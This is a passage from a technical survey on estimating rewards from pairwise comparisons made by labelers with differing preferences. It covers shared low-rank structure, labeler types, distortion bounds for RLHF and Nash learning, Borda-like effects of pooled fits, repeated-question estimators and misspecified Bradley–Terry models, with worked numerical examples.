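The term r² replaces the d in the bound for fitting each labeler separately, and the d/k term is the error from learning U, which falls as labelers join. Up to a constant, the welfare loss is at most the total error times the best policy's largest coverage coefficient across labelers. The rate is the same for average welfare, the Nash rule and the egalitarian rule. To give the last two a zero point, Zhong and colleagues add one fixed constant to all rewards, and they note that a different constant can change the best policy.

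The table shows the numerator under the square root for d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The constants in the two bounds may differ, so only large gaps are meaningful.

| Labelers | Shared directions | Separate fit | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 801 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,010 | 81 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1,015 | 121 |

In the first row, the number of unknowns falls by a factor of 50, but the bound on the squared error falls by only a fifth. Part of this gap comes from an extra factor of r in the proof. Zhong and colleagues' lower bound on the loss is proportional to √(r/n), and they link the remaining gap of √r to an open problem in statistics.

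The theorem also assumes that each labeler has made many more comparisons (n) than there are features (d), which is the requirement that sharing was supposed to remove. It shows that sharing improves estimates for labelers who already have enough data, but it doesn't cover PRISM or the Arena. The policy guarantee has the same limitation, because it measures coverage with the inverse of the full Σ_i, which doesn't exist when n is below d.

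The simulation also gives each labeler many comparisons. It has 24 labelers, 24 features and three shared directions, and the minimum number of comparisons per labeler ranges from 150 to 3,000. The joint fit lost less Nash welfare than separate or pooled fits at every sample size. Ignoring constants, the bounds predict no advantage over separate fits, because the numerator is 44 for the joint fit and 30 for separate fits. The method can therefore do better than its theory predicts. Neither the proof nor the simulation covers the case of 27 comparisons per person.

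Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, allow the shared part to be any function from a given class, such as a neural network, that maps the d features to r. Their bound has one term for the shared function, which all kn comparisons help to estimate, and one of order r/n for the personal vector. They prove a similar result for a new labeler, for whom only a personal vector is estimated, using the shared function already learned from other labelers' comparisons. Here too, one assumption requires a labeler's comparisons to be representative under all candidate functions at once. For linear functions, this takes on the order of d comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

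Even if U were known perfectly, each labeler would still have to answer many comparisons. For a coverage coefficient of 2 and ten directions, the r/n rate implies on the order of 4,000 comparisons per labeler for an error of 0.1 in a policy's value, ignoring constants. This is a hundredth of the 400,000 that the same calculation gives for 1,000 separate weights, but it is still far more than anyone has collected.

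### Diverse labelers

Both papers assume that the labelers are diverse, because a direction of taste can't be learned from people who don't vary in it. Zhong and colleagues require the personal vectors to span all r directions, with the strongest direction at most a constant factor stronger than the weakest. Some pairs of labelers can still agree under this condition. Similarly, Park and colleagues require the total squared weight in the weakest direction to be at least a constant times k/r, so that no direction gets much less than an equal share.

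This condition is hard to meet when a taste is rare. Suppose there are two shared directions, and 990 labelers care only about the first and 10 only about the second. The ratio between the strongest and weakest directions is then 99. Formally, the condition allows a constant of 99, but the bounds don't show how quickly they deteriorate as the constant grows. They deteriorate because only the ten labelers' comparisons contain information about the second direction. A joint fit therefore learns last about people with unusual tastes, for whom the case for separate rewards is strongest.

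In the low-rank model, the data can determine θ_i without determining U and w_i, because mixing the columns of U and adjusting w_i to match gives the same rewards. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, but it matters for describing how labelers disagree. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies judges who compare a fixed set of items, where each judge has a separate score for every item. It splits these scores into a consensus, each judge's sensitivity to that consensus, and a low-rank remainder.

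They make this split unique, up to sign changes in the remainder, by defining the consensus as the average of the judges' scores, requiring the remainder to be orthogonal to it, and assuming that the remainder's singular values are all different. In their example, a coding expert scores a correct but terse answer 1 and a polished answer with a fatal bug ½, while two generalists each score them −½ and 1¼. The consensus and a pooled fit both rank the buggy answer first, but the remainder shows that the expert disagrees.

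The main result requires each judge's comparisons to link all the items, as in the chains described in the section on coverage. The designer could then identify each judge's scores without any shared structure. The result therefore makes the estimates easier to interpret but does not reduce the data needed from each judge. Yu and colleagues also treat judges with unconnected comparisons, under further constraints. The main result suits language models acting as judges, because they can answer as often as the designer likes. A judge's sensitivity is ambiguous in the same way as the length of θ_i.

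### Sorting labelers into types

A stronger assumption is that labelers fall into a few types, and everyone of the same type has the same reward. With ten types and 1,000 features, there are 10,000 weights to estimate, and the only unknown specific to each labeler is their type. This is a special case of the low-rank model in which U contains the types' rewards and w_i selects the one for labeler i.

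A few answers can be enough to identify a labeler's type. Suppose the designer knows the rewards of two types, and in every pair each type favors a different option by a reward difference of 1. After three answers, the designer assigns about 18% of labelers to the wrong type, and after 27 answers fewer than 1%. Types that disagree on fewer pairs, or less strongly, take more answers to tell apart.

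Usually the designer also has to find the types. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) set the number of types in advance and then find them by repeating two steps. They assign each labeler to the reward model under which that labeler's choices are most probable, then refit each reward model to its assigned labelers. Finally, they apply the max–min rule, which labelers can manipulate, to the types.

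In their larger experiment, GPT-4 played 60 labelers, half with each of two sets of instructions. After four rounds, the method had sorted all of them correctly. To show the effect of pooling, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained a single reward model on both groups together, varying their relative sizes. With equal groups, it predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group had ten times as many labelers, it predicted 72% of that group's choices but only 42% of the minority's. Policies trained on that pooled reward beat the original model in only about 45% of comparisons judged by the minority's criteria, against 56% to 60% for the max–min method. There were only 50 test prompts, but the gap appeared in all three datasets.

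These labelers did belong to two types, and the method was given that number. With few answers per person, it can also find types that don't exist, because the sorting step treats the luck in each person's answers as a trait of that person. Suppose nobody has any preference between two options, and each labeler compares them three times. Sorting labelers into two types puts those who chose the first option two or three times in one group and the rest in the other. The first group then picks the first option 75% of the time and the second group 25%, which gives estimated rewards of +1.10 and −1.10. Repeating the two steps doesn't change this result. Even with 27 answers each, the groups would pick the first option 58% and 42% of the time.

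Park and colleagues analyse a similar method and find that having more types makes it easier to fit each labeler but leaves more to estimate. Their bound on the average loss contains a term for how much labelers differ from the rest of their group, which more data cannot remove. The rest of the bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons per labeler, so halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. They attribute part of this slow rate to the need for a proof that covers every possible way of sorting the labelers.

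### Features learned from the labelers

All the linear theory so far takes φ as given, but Barreto and colleagues learn it from the comparisons. Their reward-feature model is a language model with r outputs instead of one, and each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of those outputs. Training fits the network and all labelers' weights together. For a new labeler, the designer freezes the network and fits only that labeler's r weights by ordinary logistic regression. Barreto and colleagues say that two other groups proposed the same design at about the same time.

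The test used about 61,000 pairs of answers and artificial labelers, who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model had access only to the labelers' choices, not the properties. After 30 comparisons from a new labeler, it predicted that labeler's other choices well, and learning 32 or more features made it robust to disagreement among the labelers. With only 10 comparisons from each of 500 new labelers, it was right about 70% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same 10 examples in their prompt.

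Fitting individual weights on top of a network trained without labeler identities was no better than not personalising at all. If half the population likes long answers and half dislikes them, length barely affects the pooled choices, so training on those choices does little to make the network represent length. Labeler identities are therefore useful for finding the features, before any individual's weights are estimated.

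The artificial labelers never made a mistake, so this test covers only which side a person is on. It doesn't measure how strong the person's preferences are, which a designer needs to know to add up rewards. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used 8 to 10 existing reward models as labelers and held each one out in turn. With 50 comparisons for adaptation, their method matched or beat the baselines in most cases.

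Kirk and colleagues tried a related method on real people. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the PRISM data with a personal input for each participant, which was a weighted combination of components that all participants shared. They trained a second copy on the same data without the personal inputs. The 530 returning participants then talked to both copies, the original model, and a version with a description of the user in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

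| Model | First choice after one answer | Rating out of 100, relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Personal inputs | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from pooled training. Personal inputs added about 1.5 points in the ratings, and their lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after a correction for multiple tests. Individual differences may matter little in such conversations, or 27 comparisons may have been too few to learn them, and the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. Pooled training can also adapt to people indirectly, since different people ask different questions.

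The same study shows that simulated labelers can mislead about the value of personalisation even when their average results look right. GPT-4o read each participant's conversations and, answering as that participant, named their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Averaged over everyone, the simulated results were close to the human ones, but pooled training came out ahead of personal inputs in the simulation.

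### The error that more answers cannot remove

Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound that seems to rule out perfect estimation. Take any fixed method of predicting choices from a labeler's identity, and let its loss on each comparison lie between 0 and 1. With k labelers and n comparisons each, the average loss in the data differs from the average loss in the whole population by at most

(1/(3k)) · [g + √(g² + 18gk(V_within/n + V_between))], with g = log(2/δ).

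V_within is how much the loss varies across a single labeler's comparisons, and V_between is how much the average loss varies across labelers. As the number of comparisons per labeler, n, grows, V_within/n goes to zero but V_between stays the same, so with a fixed number of labelers some error remains no matter how many comparisons each one makes.

The error concerns people who gave no feedback. Unlimited comparisons with full coverage would still reveal the exact parameters of the k labelers who answered, and therefore the social welfare W, which averages over only those k people. The error matters if the labelers are supposed to represent a larger public, because even perfect estimates for 100 labelers cover only a sample of that public.

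For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different person. With V_within = 0.16, V_between = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.069 for 100 people making 10,000 comparisons in total and 0.012 for 10,000 people making one each. Collecting one comparison per person is therefore a good way to check how well a given predictor works across a population, but it is not enough to build one, because a single answer reveals almost nothing about that person's w_i. The theory of separate rewards requires many answers from each labeler, which leaves fewer labelers for a representative sample.

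### Labelers who do not fit the shared structure

With shared directions, the designer needs only to know U exactly and have enough comparisons from each labeler, in all r directions, to determine w_i, rather than estimate d weights perfectly for each one. This works only if θ_i is a combination of the columns of U. If it isn't, the estimate approaches the wrong parameter as data are added.

Suppose again that the designer has learned the single direction (2, −1) from most labelers, and that the colleague from the first section, whose weights are (1, 2), joins as a labeler. If the colleague's comparisons vary detail and caution equally often, the best fit along the shared direction is about (0.13, −0.06). The designer concludes that the colleague hardly cares about either feature, and the colleague's strong liking for caution disappears from the average.

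The outcome is worse if the labeler has only compared answers that differ in caution. These comparisons show a weight of 2 on caution, so the shared direction implies a weight of −4 on detail, where the true weight is 1. A separate fit would have left the weight on detail undetermined, and a pessimistic designer would have allowed for that uncertainty. The joint fit instead gives a confidence set that shrinks around −4 as the number of comparisons on caution grows. Pessimism doesn't protect against this error, because its guarantee holds only when the confidence set contains the true parameter.

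A designer can let each labeler depart from the shared directions, θ_i = U w_i + e_i, and penalize large departures. Enough varied comparisons will then outweigh the penalty and move the estimate towards (1, 2). The estimate will still be wrong for a labeler who never compared answers that differ in detail, because their answers give no evidence against the −4. Asking that labeler a few questions about detail would fix this.

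Testing predictions on held-out answers can show that the shared structure works for most people, but it is a weak test for any one of them. If a PRISM participant's 27 comparisons are split into 20 for fitting and 7 for testing, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The model would often get the same score on a labeler whose choices it predicts correctly 73% of the time as on one whose choices it predicts no better than chance.

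## Recovering the average reward without knowing each labeler's

With linear rewards, average welfare depends on the labelers' parameters only through their mean, θ̄ = (θ₁ + … + θ_k) / k, because W(π) = ⟨θ̄, z(π)⟩. A designer who only wants to maximize welfare therefore needs just the d entries of θ̄ instead of all kd parameters. Since most people answer few questions, it would be convenient to estimate θ̄ directly by asking many people one or two questions each.

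### One answer per person

Most papers on this question give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every option. The person picks A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where the inverse temperature β is the same for everybody. The reward in earlier sections is β times this utility, so two options can differ in reward by at most β.

Let β = 4, and suppose that 60% of users prefer A by 0.5 and 40% prefer B by 1. On average, B is better by 0.1. Users in the larger group pick A 88.1% of the time and those in the smaller group 1.8% of the time, so A wins

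0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 53.6%

of comparisons. More users only make this percentage more precise. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.036 would produce the same 53.6%, and there A really is better. If each user answers once and the designer knows nothing else about them, no method can tell these two populations apart.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much this ambiguity can reduce welfare. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method returns, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited users. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 2 means the method may achieve only half of the best average utility.

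Their lower bound uses one special option among many. With β = 4, let about 2% of users have utility 1 for the special option and 0 for the rest. The other 98% have utility 0 for the special option and 0.01 for each of the rest. Every pair of options then splits 50–50, so the designer can only guess which option is special. Its average utility is 0.020, while the others have 0.0098. With enough options, the designer almost always guesses wrong and the distortion is close to 2.07. For general β, this construction gives

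D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

### Which methods reach the bound

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) attains D(β) exactly. It fits no reward, and instead looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other available policy. The proof replaces the logistic curve by straight lines. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

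σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β.

The inequality holds when u is larger because the curve lies below its tangent at zero, and when v is larger because the curve is convex there. Suppose u is a user's utility from the Nash policy and v is their utility from the policy with the highest welfare. Averaged over users, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half the time. The Nash policy therefore achieves at least a fraction 4ℓ of the highest welfare, and 1/(4ℓ) equals D(β).

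RLHF with a pooled reward does worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a penalty or limit on moving away from the reference policy, its distortion is at most D(β)² and, for large β, at least about β.

| β | How often a user picks their least favourite over their favourite | D(β), attained by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
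| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The second column assumes that the two options differ by the full range of utility. Asking each user more questions does not lower the bound D(β) for either method, because both ignore which answers came from the same person.

When the policy must stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, the bound for Nash learning stays the same, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β = 10 and there are three options. A minority of 0.02% has utility 1 for b and 0 for a and c. Everyone else has utility 1 for c, 0.1 for a and 0 for b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which almost always wins, but b beats it slightly more often than a does because of the minority. The pooled fit therefore ranks b above a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the designer has to choose between a and b, and picks b, although a has 500 times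 the average utility. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. If the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF is unbounded even for a fixed β.

The example requires most of the comparisons to involve an option that the reference policy rarely produces. Developers, however, often draw both answers in a comparison from a model close to the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the comparisons come from the reference policy itself.

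Distortion also depends on where utility is zero, which comparisons cannot show. In the opening example, if the first group values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the second values A at 0 and B at 1, the averages are 0.3 and 0.4, so choosing A gives a loss of 0.1 and a ratio of 1.33. If the first group values them at 1 and 0.5 instead, every answer has the same probability and the loss is still 0.1, but the ratio is only 1.17.

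Knowing which group a user belongs to can reduce the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the policy respond to group memberships that the designer already knows, for example from a user's settings. With one comparison per user, their method reaches the limit D(β) in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. It does better in groups whose members want similar things. With enough data, a group loses at most D(β) − 1 times the gap between giving all members their own favourites and giving them the best single policy. That gap is zero if all members share a favourite. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. In the opening example, a designer who could tell the 60% from the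 40% would give each group what it prefers.

### What the pooled fit ranks instead

As mentioned earlier, a pooled fit ranks options by their Borda count, which can differ from the ranking by average utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed this, and Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, restate the result and extend it to DPO. The reason is short. Suppose every option has its own reward r and both options in a pair come independently from a distribution D. At the maximum of the likelihood, the slope is zero for each option y, so

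Σ D(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ D(y′) · P(y beats y′),

where both sums run over the alternatives y′. The right side is the Borda count of y. The left side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every option. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

The Borda count depends on D, so the choice of which options to compare can change the winner even with unlimited data. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the users give three answers the rewards 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward and wins the Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the options shown, but the first answer wins when that share is 4%.

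The rule can also favour an option that hardly anyone likes much. Suppose a third of users give long summaries a reward of 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. Another third give short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0, and the last third give medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either, so the pooled fit ranks them first.

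To find out how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew surveys of Americans. Changing how often each answer appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the winner for 136. The choice of comparisons made no difference for most questions, but this doesn't show that the Borda ranking matched the average reward.

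The Borda result assumes that the data contain each pair's true split. In practice, a pair of answers usually has one label, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They show that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. The same happens if several people label each pair and the designer keeps only the majority's choice. The Copeland rule ranks an option first if it beats every other, but it doesn't recover the average reward. In the opening example, it ranks A first because A wins the only contest, with 53.6% of the votes.

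### Asking the same person again

If each person answers the same question several times, how often they pick an option gives information about how strongly they prefer it. Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeats are needed to rank options by average utility. They sample many users, each with a task, and every user compares the same two language models n times on that task. They assume nothing about how one user's utilities relate to another's. Let ε be the smallest gap in average utility between any two models.

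The obvious method is to average the users' MLEs, but capping the estimates biases that average. The designer caps them at −1 and 1 because no true difference exceeds 1, and the cap also keeps the estimates finite for users with unanimous records. In the opening example, the users who prefer B by 1 are already at the limit, so their estimates can be too small but never too large. With 20 repeats, their estimates average 0.91. The other group's estimates average 0.55 instead of 0.5, and both errors favour A.

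Adding users does not remove this bias. Aiyer and Shao construct a population in which slightly more than a third of users prefer one model by 1 and the rest prefer the other by ½, so the preferences nearly cancel on average. With n repeats per user, the first group's bias shrinks only as 1/√n, and the ranking is wrong whenever this bias exceeds the true gap. The method therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² repeats per user.

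A better estimate starts from a series. If p is the probability that the user picks A, the log-odds are

log(p / (1 − p)) = (p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …

Here p^k is the probability that A wins k times in a row, so k answers are enough to estimate the kth term without bias. With n answers, the designer can estimate the first n terms. The omitted terms shrink at least as fast as σ(β)^k, so the remaining bias falls exponentially with n. On the order of log(1/ε) answers are therefore enough to reduce it to ε.

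For w wins in n comparisons, the MLE uses log(w / (n − w)). The corrected estimate instead uses H_w − H_(n−w), where H_w = 1 + ½ + … + 1/w and H₀ = 0, and it stays finite for unanimous records. For 20 wins in 20, it gives about 3.60, while the MLE is infinite. For 15 wins in 20, it gives 1.03, while the MLE is 1.10. Dividing by β turns these rewards into utilities. The table shows what both methods would give for the opening example with unlimited users, where the true average difference between A and B is −0.10.

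| Repeats per user | Average of capped MLEs | Average of corrected estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 10 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 20 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Here, the correction helps only after many repeats, because β = 4 makes σ(β) about 0.98 and the series converges slowly. Aiyer and Shao treat β as a constant, but for a gap of 0.01, the number of repeats their proof needs to guarantee a small enough bias rises from 28 at β = 1 to about 550 at β = 4.

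They also show that the capped MLE can be corrected with a lookup table, which replaces each possible estimate with a value chosen so that the average is nearly right for every true difference. This also takes on the order of log(1/ε) repeats, but the replacement values can be large, so the proof requires more users.

### Why a logarithm is the best possible

If each user answers the same comparison n times, a particular sequence of answers with w wins has probability p^w(1 − p)^(n−w), a polynomial in p of degree n. Its average over the population depends only on the first n moments of p, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. Two populations with the same first n moments therefore produce the same distribution of data, however many users answer.

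Two populations can agree on the first n moments of p and still differ in their average log-odds, because the log-odds are not a polynomial in p. Aiyer and Shao construct such pairs whose average utility differences have opposite signs. Each difference has magnitude at least the error of the best degree-n polynomial approximation to the log-odds, divided by β. That error shrinks no faster than tanh(β/4)ⁿ/n, so every method needs on the order of log(1/ε) repeats in the worst case. The opening example illustrates the case n = 1, since both populations have an average p of 53.6%.

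For β = 4 and a gap of 0.01, this argument shows that at least 7 repeats are necessary. The guarantee for the corrected estimate holds from about 550 repeats. The two results agree on the rate, but the number actually needed could be anywhere from 7 to about 550.

This limit applies to the most repeats any user might have to give, and the average can be much lower. In the randomized version, the designer draws a number K for each user, asks the same question K times, and estimates only the first K terms of the series. Later terms get more weight to make up for being estimated less often. The chance that a user is asked a kth time is ρ^(k−1)/k, where ρ lies between σ(β) and 1. With ρ halfway between those two, as in the experiments, users are asked fewer than 2.4 times on average for β = 1 and fewer than 4.8 times for β = 4, however small ε is. But with β = 4, about 0.4% of users would have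 to answer the same question at least 100 times unless the designer sets a lower maximum.

### Tests on simulated and Arena-based populations

Aiyer and Shao tested the methods with β = 1 on synthetic populations and on one built from Chatbot Arena votes. To build the second, they sorted prompts into 30 clusters, fitted a Bradley–Terry model in each, and rescaled the scores of five language models so that their average utilities were 0.005 apart. They tried the actual mix of clusters and a mix chosen to make the capped MLE fail, with each cluster's weight allowed to change by up to a factor of five. The table shows the smallest number of repeats, among those tested, that gives the right ranking with unlimited users.

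| Population | Capped MLE | Lookup table | Corrected estimate | Randomized, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, strong disagreement, gap 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Synthetic, strong disagreement, gap 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Arena, actual mix | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Arena, adversarial mix | 96 | 16 | 4 | 1.8 |

With the actual mix, one comparison was enough. Even when the population was 80% of the way to the adversarial mix, the simple method ranked the models correctly. So the method can fail, but it did not fail under ordinary conditions in this dataset. But the disagreement in this test is between kinds of prompts, and a test of disagreement between people could turn out differently.

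An estimate that gives the correct ranking with unlimited users can also need a great many users in practice. In the adversarial Arena population with 32 repeats per user, the corrected estimate gave the right ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 users and in 99.95% with a million. Those simulations used 3.2 million and 32 million comparisons respectively, while the August 2024 release of Arena votes had 1.8 million in total.

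### Whether repeat answers are independent

All of these results assume that a person's repeated answers are independent draws with the same probability p. A person who sees the same two answers again may simply remember what they chose. Gölz and colleagues allow a user's answers to the same pair to be perfectly correlated in their model. Aiyer and Shao draw every repeat independently in their simulations, so they do not test the effect of remembered choices.

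If people always repeat their first answer, asking them the same question again adds no information. In the opening example, the corrected estimate with 20 repeats is then +0.06 in favour of A, and it grows with more repeats. Partial memory has a similar effect. Suppose a person has no preference but, when asked a second time, repeats the earlier answer half the time and otherwise picks at random. The two answers then agree 75% of the time. Independent answers would agree that often only if the person preferred one option by a reward difference of about 1.8.

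If the randomness in the model represents momentary inattention, asking the same person again later gives a new independent draw. But the randomness may also represent lasting details of taste that the features leave out. In that case, the person will give the same answer every time, and no number of repeats will reveal p.

With linear rewards, the designer can use different prompts instead of repeating one, because any two pairs with the same feature difference x have the same p for a given labeler. This makes memory less of a problem, but the answers provide the right information only if the features capture everything the labeler cares about.

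### Symmetric disagreement

A designer with one answer per person can still recover the direction of θ̄ by making an assumption about how people differ. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes that the population is symmetric, meaning that opposite deviations from the mean parameter are equally common. A normal distribution of parameters, which economists often use, has this property.

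If labelers' reward differences between two options are distributed symmetrically around their average, the option with the higher average reward wins more than half of the comparisons between them. When the average difference is zero, each labeler who prefers one option by some amount has a counterpart who prefers the other by the same amount, so the comparisons split 50–50. Raising every labeler's difference in favor of one option by the same amount raises that option's share above half.

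The symmetry condition has to hold for differences between options. The paper's general version only requires each option's utility to vary symmetrically, which is not enough. Suppose three equal groups of labelers deviate from the average by −1, 0 and 1 on one option and by 0, 1 and −1 on another. Each option's deviations are symmetric, but the differences are −1, −1 and 2. If the two options have equal average rewards, the first wins only 47% of the time instead of 50%. The linear version rules this out by assuming that the whole parameter vector is symmetric.

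Even with a symmetric population, the pooled fit can get the direction of θ̄ wrong. Aouad and colleagues show that if the feature differences are normally distributed around zero, the pooled parameter points in the direction of a mean of the θ_i weighted by the average variance of each labeler's answers. Labelers who answer consistently therefore count for less. For example, suppose half the labelers have θ_i = (5, 1) and half have θ_i = (−3, 1), and the two feature differences are independent with variance 1. Then θ̄ is (1, 1), but the pooled fit points roughly in the direction (0.2, 1), more than 30 degrees away.

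The sign estimator chooses the direction that correctly predicts the most individual answers. It ignores how large the predicted difference is, so a confident labeler's answers count no less than anyone else's. With symmetry and some conditions on the features, the estimated direction approaches that of θ̄, and its angular error shrinks like N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of comparisons. Halving the error takes eight times as much data, versus four times for an ordinary MLE. Finding the best direction exactly is computationally hard in general, so the implementation replaces the count with a smooth function that becomes steeper during training. The method doesn't estimate the length of θ̄, but the policy with the highest welfare depends only on the direction.

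To test the method without imposing symmetry, Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play 200 people based on their survey answers. They fitted a linear reward to each persona and simulated choices from those rewards. With 200,000 comparisons, the sign estimator's direction was 41 degrees from the true mean, while the pooled fit's was 63 degrees away. The sign estimator disagreed with the average preference on about 8% of pairs, compared with about 12% for the pooled fit. It also did better than sorting labelers into two, three or five types, even though it didn't use their identities. The personas disagreed only mildly, with choice probabilities about 10 percentage points apart on average, so the test doesn't cover populations with a small minority who have very strong preferences.

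The symmetry assumption is also least plausible when such minorities exist. In the opening example, 60% of users deviate from the average by 0.6 in one direction and 40% by 0.9 in the other. These deviations are not symmetric, and the sign estimator picks A. When symmetry holds, the average and the majority agree on every pair. The median rule needs a similar condition to converge to the best policy, so a designer willing to assume symmetry could use either the sign estimator or the median rule, depending on whether strategic answers are a concern.

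### Two labels from one person, or one from each type

Shirali and colleagues study how much it helps to know a little about who gave each answer. Their first method needs only pairs of answers from the same person. A model learns from these pairs how likely one person is to give any two answers together, which gives the variance of the choice probability p between people. The method then uses this variance to correct DPO for the curvature of the logistic function. In a synthetic test with three types of users, the correction moved the policy from a compromise in the middle towards the options with the highest average reward. But two answers per person determine at most two moments of p, so by the argument of Aiyer and Shao, no correction of this kind can be right for every population.

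The other method is exact but needs a label from every type of user on every pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Since the types answer independently, the odds that they all pick A rather than all pick B are the product of their individual odds:

P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …),

where Δ_u is how much more reward type u gets from A. The unanimous answers therefore follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward difference is exactly the sum over types. This avoids the problem of memory, because the answers come from different people, but everyone of the same type must have the same reward.

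Unanimity can be very rare, however. The opening population can be treated as five equally common types, three that prefer A by a reward of 2 and two that prefer B by 4. The reward differences, A minus B, sum to −2, so B has the higher average reward, and B wins 88% of the unanimous answers. But the types are unanimous on only about one question in 540, so it takes 2,700 labels on average to get one usable comparison.

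Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO and other methods without a separate reward model cannot use the other 539 questions as well. If there are more than three types, any such method that converges to the best policy for every population must discard all questions on which the types disagree. The designer can keep those questions by fitting a reward for each type and averaging the rewards. This again requires estimating separate rewards, but for a handful of types instead of every labeler.

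## When no linear Bradley–Terry reward fits the labeler

Nearly everything so far has assumed that some parameter θ_i describes each labeler exactly, so the designer only has to find it. Suppose instead that a labeler prefers medium-length answers, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0 for lengths 1, 2 and 3, and chooses between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from those rewards. The designer fits the reward θ · length, which cannot rank length 2 above both 1 and 3. The table shows what happens with unlimited data.

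| Pairs the labeler sees | How often the longer answer wins | Estimated weight on length | Length the designer picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 with 2 | 73% | 1 | 3 |
| Only 2 with 3 | 27% | −1 | 1 |
| Both equally often | 50% | 0 | any |
| 1 with 2 three times as often | 62% | 0.47 | 3 |

After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 0.02. A designer who showed the first kind of pair would be confident that the weight is close to 1, and one who showed the second kind would be just as confident that it is close to −1. Both would pick an answer worth 0 to the labeler, although an answer worth 1 is available.

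The median rule needs only the sign of the labeler's weight on length, but here even the sign depends on which pairs the designer asks about. The same labeler can therefore count as a vote for longer answers or for shorter ones. A direct vote on a pair the labeler has judged is still reliable, because the labeler prefers length 2 to both alternatives. The error comes from using the fitted linear reward to predict the labeler's choices on other pairs.

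### The closest model under the pairs shown

Suppose the labeler picks the first option in a pair with probability p, and the fitted model gives it probability q. The average negative log-likelihood for that pair is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) doesn't depend on the fit, and KL(p‖q), the KL divergence between the two choice probabilities, is zero only if they are equal. With unlimited data, the MLE therefore minimizes the average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the labeler saw it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove this in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* without assuming anything about how the choices arise. If some reward in the model matches every p, the fit reproduces the choice probabilities for all the pairs in the data, whatever their frequencies. If none does, the fit's errors depend on those frequencies.

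The estimate approaches this closest parameter at the usual rate, because the earlier error bound relies on the log-likelihood's slope averaging zero at the target, which is also true at the closest parameter. The confidence ellipsoid therefore shrinks around a parameter that doesn't describe the labeler, and pessimism doesn't protect against this mismatch.

Full coverage doesn't help either. In all four rows of the table, the two answers differ in length by 1, so Σ_i = 1 and each policy's coverage coefficient is the same in every row. The coefficients depend only on the features in the model, so they cannot reveal a curve that those features leave out. Showing all three pairs equally often gives a weight of 0, but that weight, like the others, depends on the frequencies chosen.

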